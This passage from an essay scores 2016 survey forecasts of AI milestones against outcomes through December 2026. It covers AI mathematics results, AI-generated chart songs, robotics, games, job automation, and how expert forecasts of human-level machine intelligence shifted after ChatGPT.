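The milestone for research mathematics is more demanding, since machines had to come up with publishable theorems as well as prove them "routinely and autonomously". On 10 June 2026, as the ten years were ending, Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems. By July, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI systems had made "significant autonomous contributions" to research, for example on the unit distance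 problem. In August OpenAI announced results on ten problems where nobody had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits them to an internal version of its next major model.

OpenAI published far more on 6 October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI classed 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Forty-two percent came with a complete proof in Lean. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for work at the frontier. Results took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, which they put very roughly at $100 to $1,000 each. Most of the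 results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

The best-known result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. If it is true, all the important zeros of the zeta function have a real part of exactly ½. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above ⅞. Previously, nobody had been able to rule out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. As a result, the number of primes below x can differ from the predicted number by roughly x^(7/8) at most. For x = 10¹⁶ that is about 10¹⁴, whereas the limit would be only about 10⁸ if the full hypothesis were proved. Human experts have since worked through the proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis.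 What Happens Now?* (2026).

On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he released it as about 17 million lines of code, and that two organisations responsible for maintaining Lean and its library endorsed it the next day. Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore weaker evidence of autonomy than OpenAI's October papers, although the problem was much harder.

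Results from between June and December 2026 still count, because the survey defined a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year. The October papers meet the requirements that the work be routine and autonomous. The choice of theorems is more doubtful, since OpenAI gave the model its problems, and a machine that can settle a famous question may still be poor at thinking of new questions that mathematicians care about. But many of these theorems are far harder than a top journal requires, and a laboratory that wanted its model to propose its own theorems could probably have achieved that within a year. Whether the milestone was reached is a matter of judgement, but "reached" is the more reasonable answer.

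Researchers had expected the Putnam milestone to take about 34 years, but it took nine and a half. They expected research mathematics to take about 43 years, and it took around ten. Both forecasts were off by well over the factor of 1.5 that Levermore had thought a sensible range.

### Songs, essays and novels

Researchers gave machines a 27.5 percent chance of composing a song good enough for the American Top 40 within ten years. In November 2025 an AI-generated song called "Walk My Walk" led Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart, according to Good Morning America's *What to know about the AI-generated country song* (2025). That chart covers only paid downloads in one genre. Pulse Nigeria's *AI-generated song tops global iTunes chart* reports that in April 2026 another AI-generated song reached first place on iTunes in the United States and worldwide.

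The main American singles chart also counts streaming and radio play, so a song can lead iTunes without entering the Top 40. Science Friday's *AI Music Is On The Charts. Where Does It Go From Here?* (2026) says AI songs are on "the Billboard top 100 charts", which is too vague to show whether any reached the Top 40. But the question was whether the song would be good enough, and one that outsells every other song in the country probably is. Chart positions also don't show how much of a song a person wrote, so this verdict is less certain than the one on the Putnam.

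The school essay had a 25 percent chance. It had to earn high grades in a high-school history class and pass plagiarism detectors. Levermore judged in February 2023 that machines could not yet do this. That was very unlikely to still be true in June 2026, because the model behind the October papers wrote a 199-page article on number theory. Plagiarism detectors, as people understood them in 2016, look for copied text, so a newly written essay would pass. The question did not mention programs that try to recognise machine writing.

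Writing a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list had the lowest probability, 1 percent. Levermore counted this milestone as not reached. It is unusually hard to judge because an author's fame and a publisher's advertising budget affect sales as much as the writing does.

### Robots and games

Researchers were more confident about physical work. They gave machines a 55 percent chance of folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee within ten years, and a 57.5 percent chance of assembling any LEGO set. They gave a two-legged robot a 30 percent chance of beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres. Levermore found that machines had done none of these by February 2023, but the ten-year period would not end for more than three years.

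Under the survey's test, one public demonstration is enough to show that a task is feasible, but the lack of one shows little unless a leading laboratory has seriously tried. The best example is the video game Angry Birds. Researchers gave machines a 90 percent chance of playing new levels better than the best people within ten years, and by 2023 machines had not done so. But few laboratories had much reason to spend a year on the game, and respondents had been told to ignore whether anyone would choose to.

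For StarCraft 2, a fast strategy game, the probability was 70 percent. The machine had to win at least half its games against the best players "given a video of the screen", so a program that read the positions of the pieces from the game's software would not qualify. Levermore judged that this milestone had not been met either.

### Scoring the ten-year forecasts

The table shows twelve of the milestones. "Open" means that the latest verdict, from February 2023, came too early to settle a forecast for June 2026.

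| Milestone | Chance within ten years | Latest evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 5% | All 12 problems solved, December 2025 (Axiom) | Reached |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 5% | Papers on 372 open problems, October 2026 (Leech and colleagues) | Reached (judgement) |
| Write a good school history essay | 25% | A 199-page mathematics paper, October 2026 (Leech and colleagues) | Reached (judgement) |
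| Compose a Top 40 song | 27.5% | First on American iTunes, April 2026 (Pulse Nigeria) | Probably reached (judgement) |
| Write simple Python code | 50% | Reached by February 2023 (Levermore) | Reached |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 70% | Reached by February 2023 (Levermore) | Reached |
| Write a bestselling novel | 1% | Not reached by February 2023 (Levermore) | Open |
| Win a 5 km race on two legs | 30% | Not reached by February 2023 (Levermore) | Open |
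| Fold laundry | 55% | Not reached by February 2023 (Levermore) | Open |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 57.5% | Not reached by February 2023 (Levermore) | Open |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 70% | Not reached by February 2023 (Levermore) | Open |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 90% | Not reached by February 2023 (Levermore) | Open |

The Brier score gives confident mistakes a large penalty. A 5 percent forecast of something that happened scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, and the researchers received that penalty twice for mathematics. A 90 percent forecast of something that did not happen scores (0.90 − 0)² = 0.81. They also receive that penalty if no laboratory could have mastered Angry Birds by June 2026.

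Two independent events that each have a 5 percent chance will both happen only once in 400 times. These two were closely related, since progress in mathematical reasoning would help with both, so the researchers may have made one large mistake instead of two.

The ten-year probabilities for all 32 milestones, published by AI Impacts, add up to about 13, which is roughly how many the researchers expected machines to reach in that time. (The total is approximate because the probabilities are medians.) Machines have reached at least fourteen: Levermore's ten, the Putnam, the theorems, the essay and the song. The researchers' total would therefore be about right even if machines had reached none of the other eighteen. Machines have very probably reached some of those since 2023, such as translating as well as a fluent amateur, which would make the researchers too cautious overall.

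The researchers were less accurate about which milestones AI would reach. Even if each of the other eighteen went the way they thought more likely, their Brier score would be 0.24, hardly better than answering "50 percent" every time. If the three judgements on theorems, essays and songs were reversed, the best possible score would improve to 0.18. The true score is probably worse than the best case, because forecasters rarely get eighteen uncertain questions right in a row.

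The forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, has held up so far. The median researcher asked for probabilities gave it a 1 percent chance within ten years, and no such machines existed in June 2026. But researchers had expected machines to do mathematical research only about two years before they could do everything. If they were right about that gap, HLMI is close. If mathematics was simply easier for machines than it looked, its early arrival is much weaker evidence of how soon they will do the rest of human work. The slow progress in robotics up to 2023 better fits the view that mathematics was easier than it looked.

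### Jobs

Researchers also estimated the probability that whole occupations could be automated within ten years. The median estimate was 50 percent for truck drivers, 30 percent for retail salespeople, 5 percent for surgeons and 0 percent for AI researchers.

A forecast of zero receives no penalty if it is right and the maximum penalty of 1 if it is wrong. Such a forecast now looks much too confident. OpenAI's August results included problems in theoretical computer science, such as how large a circuit a calculation needs, so machines could do at least part of a computer scientist's work. They may still not have been able to do the whole job, because an AI researcher also has to decide which projects are worth doing, run large experiments and work out why some fail.

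People still drove most trucks and staffed most shops in December 2026. The question was whether machines could do these jobs, not whether employers had adopted them, but low adoption is still some evidence that machines could not yet do the whole of either job. Employers would have a strong reason to buy a machine that was both better and cheaper.

Mass unemployment did not arrive by the dates some people feared. In 2014 nearly half of the technologists and others who answered Pew's online question expected AI and robots to displace more jobs than they created by 2025. More Americans had jobs in 2025 than in 2014. That does not quite refute the pessimists, since the population also grew and AI could have destroyed jobs while other parts of the economy added more. Frey and Osborne's 47 percent estimate is even harder to test, because their "decade or two" runs to 2033 and they did not forecast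 job losses.

### Which approach succeeded

In the 2012–13 poll, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machines, in their looser sense of machines that match a typical person in most professions. Respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked.

| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science (the study of the mind) | 47.9% |
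| Cognitive architectures (designs for a whole mind) | 42.0% |
| Methods learned from studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large amounts of data | 35.5% |
| Some method nobody yet knows | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

The approach that made the most progress combined large neural networks, fast hardware and a great deal of data, the fourth, fifth and sixth items on this list. More than a third of respondents expected each of these to help, but more expected help from the study of the human mind.

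By 2016 machine learning researchers thought computing power had contributed a lot to progress in AI. AI Impacts reports their estimates of how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade under different conditions. The median answer was 50 percent less if the cost of hardware had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, and also 50 percent less if researchers had made half as much progress on algorithms. Half as much effort on training data would have meant 40 percent less progress, and half as many researchers only 30 percent less. Researchers who believed this had good reason to expect that much more computing and data would bring much more progress. Most still thought general AI was decades away, perhaps because they did not expect anyone to buy as much computing as companies later did.

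OpenAI and Anthropic built their models by scaling up methods that the field already used. Such a model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This is close to what Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun had recommended, because the text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. The company then improves the model with reinforcement learning. OpenAI researchers told Scientific American that they had trained a model for the hardest school-level mathematics competitions by rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad. Towards the end they let it think for hours before answering, which brought "surprising gains".

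The researchers added that the tasks people associate with AGI would be harder to judge as right or wrong. That difference may help explain why AI succeeded at mathematics so early. A computer can check a proof, so a training program can reward the right behaviour millions of times without a human marker, but there is no comparable check for a novel or a decision about which product to sell.

Some technical objections from 2016 now look mistaken. Gary Marcus expected that learning from unlabelled data would bring no progress towards open-ended reasoning, but models have since settled decades-old mathematical problems, which would be hard to do without such reasoning. On one Putnam problem about matrices, Axiom's mathematicians tried algebra and got stuck on the general case, while AxiomProver turned the problem into one about perpendicular directions in three-dimensional space. JASON listed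 direct computation on complex symbolic data among the areas that did not seem ready for rapid progress, and formal proofs are a clear example of such data.

Other objections were sound but mattered less than the critics expected. Brenden Lake and his colleagues had stressed that people learn from far less experience than networks do. Four of the 2016 milestones tested this. One was to recognise an object after seeing one picture of it, another was to master Go from as few games as a human plays, and two were to learn video games within ten or twenty minutes. Levermore judged that machines had reached none of the four as of February 2023, although they had reached a related one, sorting pictures of unfamiliar objects into groups. Engineers had largely avoided the problem by giving networks more to learn from.

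Marcus and JASON had also favoured hybrids of neural networks and symbolic rules, and AxiomProver partly supports their view. It depends on Lean, which applies strict logical rules to symbols, to check whether proofs are correct. But more than half of OpenAI's October results had no complete Lean proof, so a hybrid was useful but not clearly necessary.

None of these results came from the cognitive architectures, reasoning systems or brain simulations that had made up most of the AGI movement. None of the most-cited authors in 2013 chose whole brain emulation, and so far they had been right about that method. But AGI researchers had also argued that people should aim at general systems straight away, and they have a good claim to have been right about this. OpenAI gave a single model problems from most broad areas of mathematics. In 2016 some of the researchers who advised the White House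 had named this kind of change, in which one method replaces several specialised ones, as a sign that general AI was getting closer.

The government's advisers were right that nobody would reach general AI by extending narrow systems one at a time. Language models gave researchers a different starting point from a Go program because they learn from text on all kinds of subjects. Few people in 2016 expected to get so far by predicting words.

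### How opinion changed after 2019

Katja Grace and other colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. The dates below are those by which the respondents, as a group, gave an event a 50 percent chance of happening.

| Year of survey | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast for tasks hardly changed in six years, while the forecast for occupations was pushed back by 26 years. Zhang and colleagues had found the same stability for tasks in 2019, when their respondents' combined forecast was 2060 under a slightly easier definition. Then the forecasts for both tasks and occupations moved much earlier within about a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two surveys, and many researchers probably changed their minds after using it or seeing others use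 it. The surveys cannot prove this, since other systems also improved that year.

Researchers reacted surprisingly late. By Levermore's count, progress up to February 2023 was roughly as fast as they had predicted in 2016, so the milestones alone gave them little reason to bring their forecast for human-level machines forward by 13 years. They may have been responding more to the kind of progress than to its speed. One program that could write code, answer questions and hold a conversation looked more like general AI than a separate program for each task would have. Both surveys came before the mathematical results of 2025 and 2026, so even the 2047 forecast reflects researchers' beliefs when machines still found high-school mathematics difficult.

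Public opinion on whether AI would be good for society changed less. Monmouth's 2023 poll found Americans about as pessimistic as in 2015. In 2018 the American public, as a group, gave a 50% chance that by 2026 machines would do almost all economically relevant work better than the typical worker. That had not happened by December 2026, but the forecast was not wrong, because it gave both outcomes equal odds.
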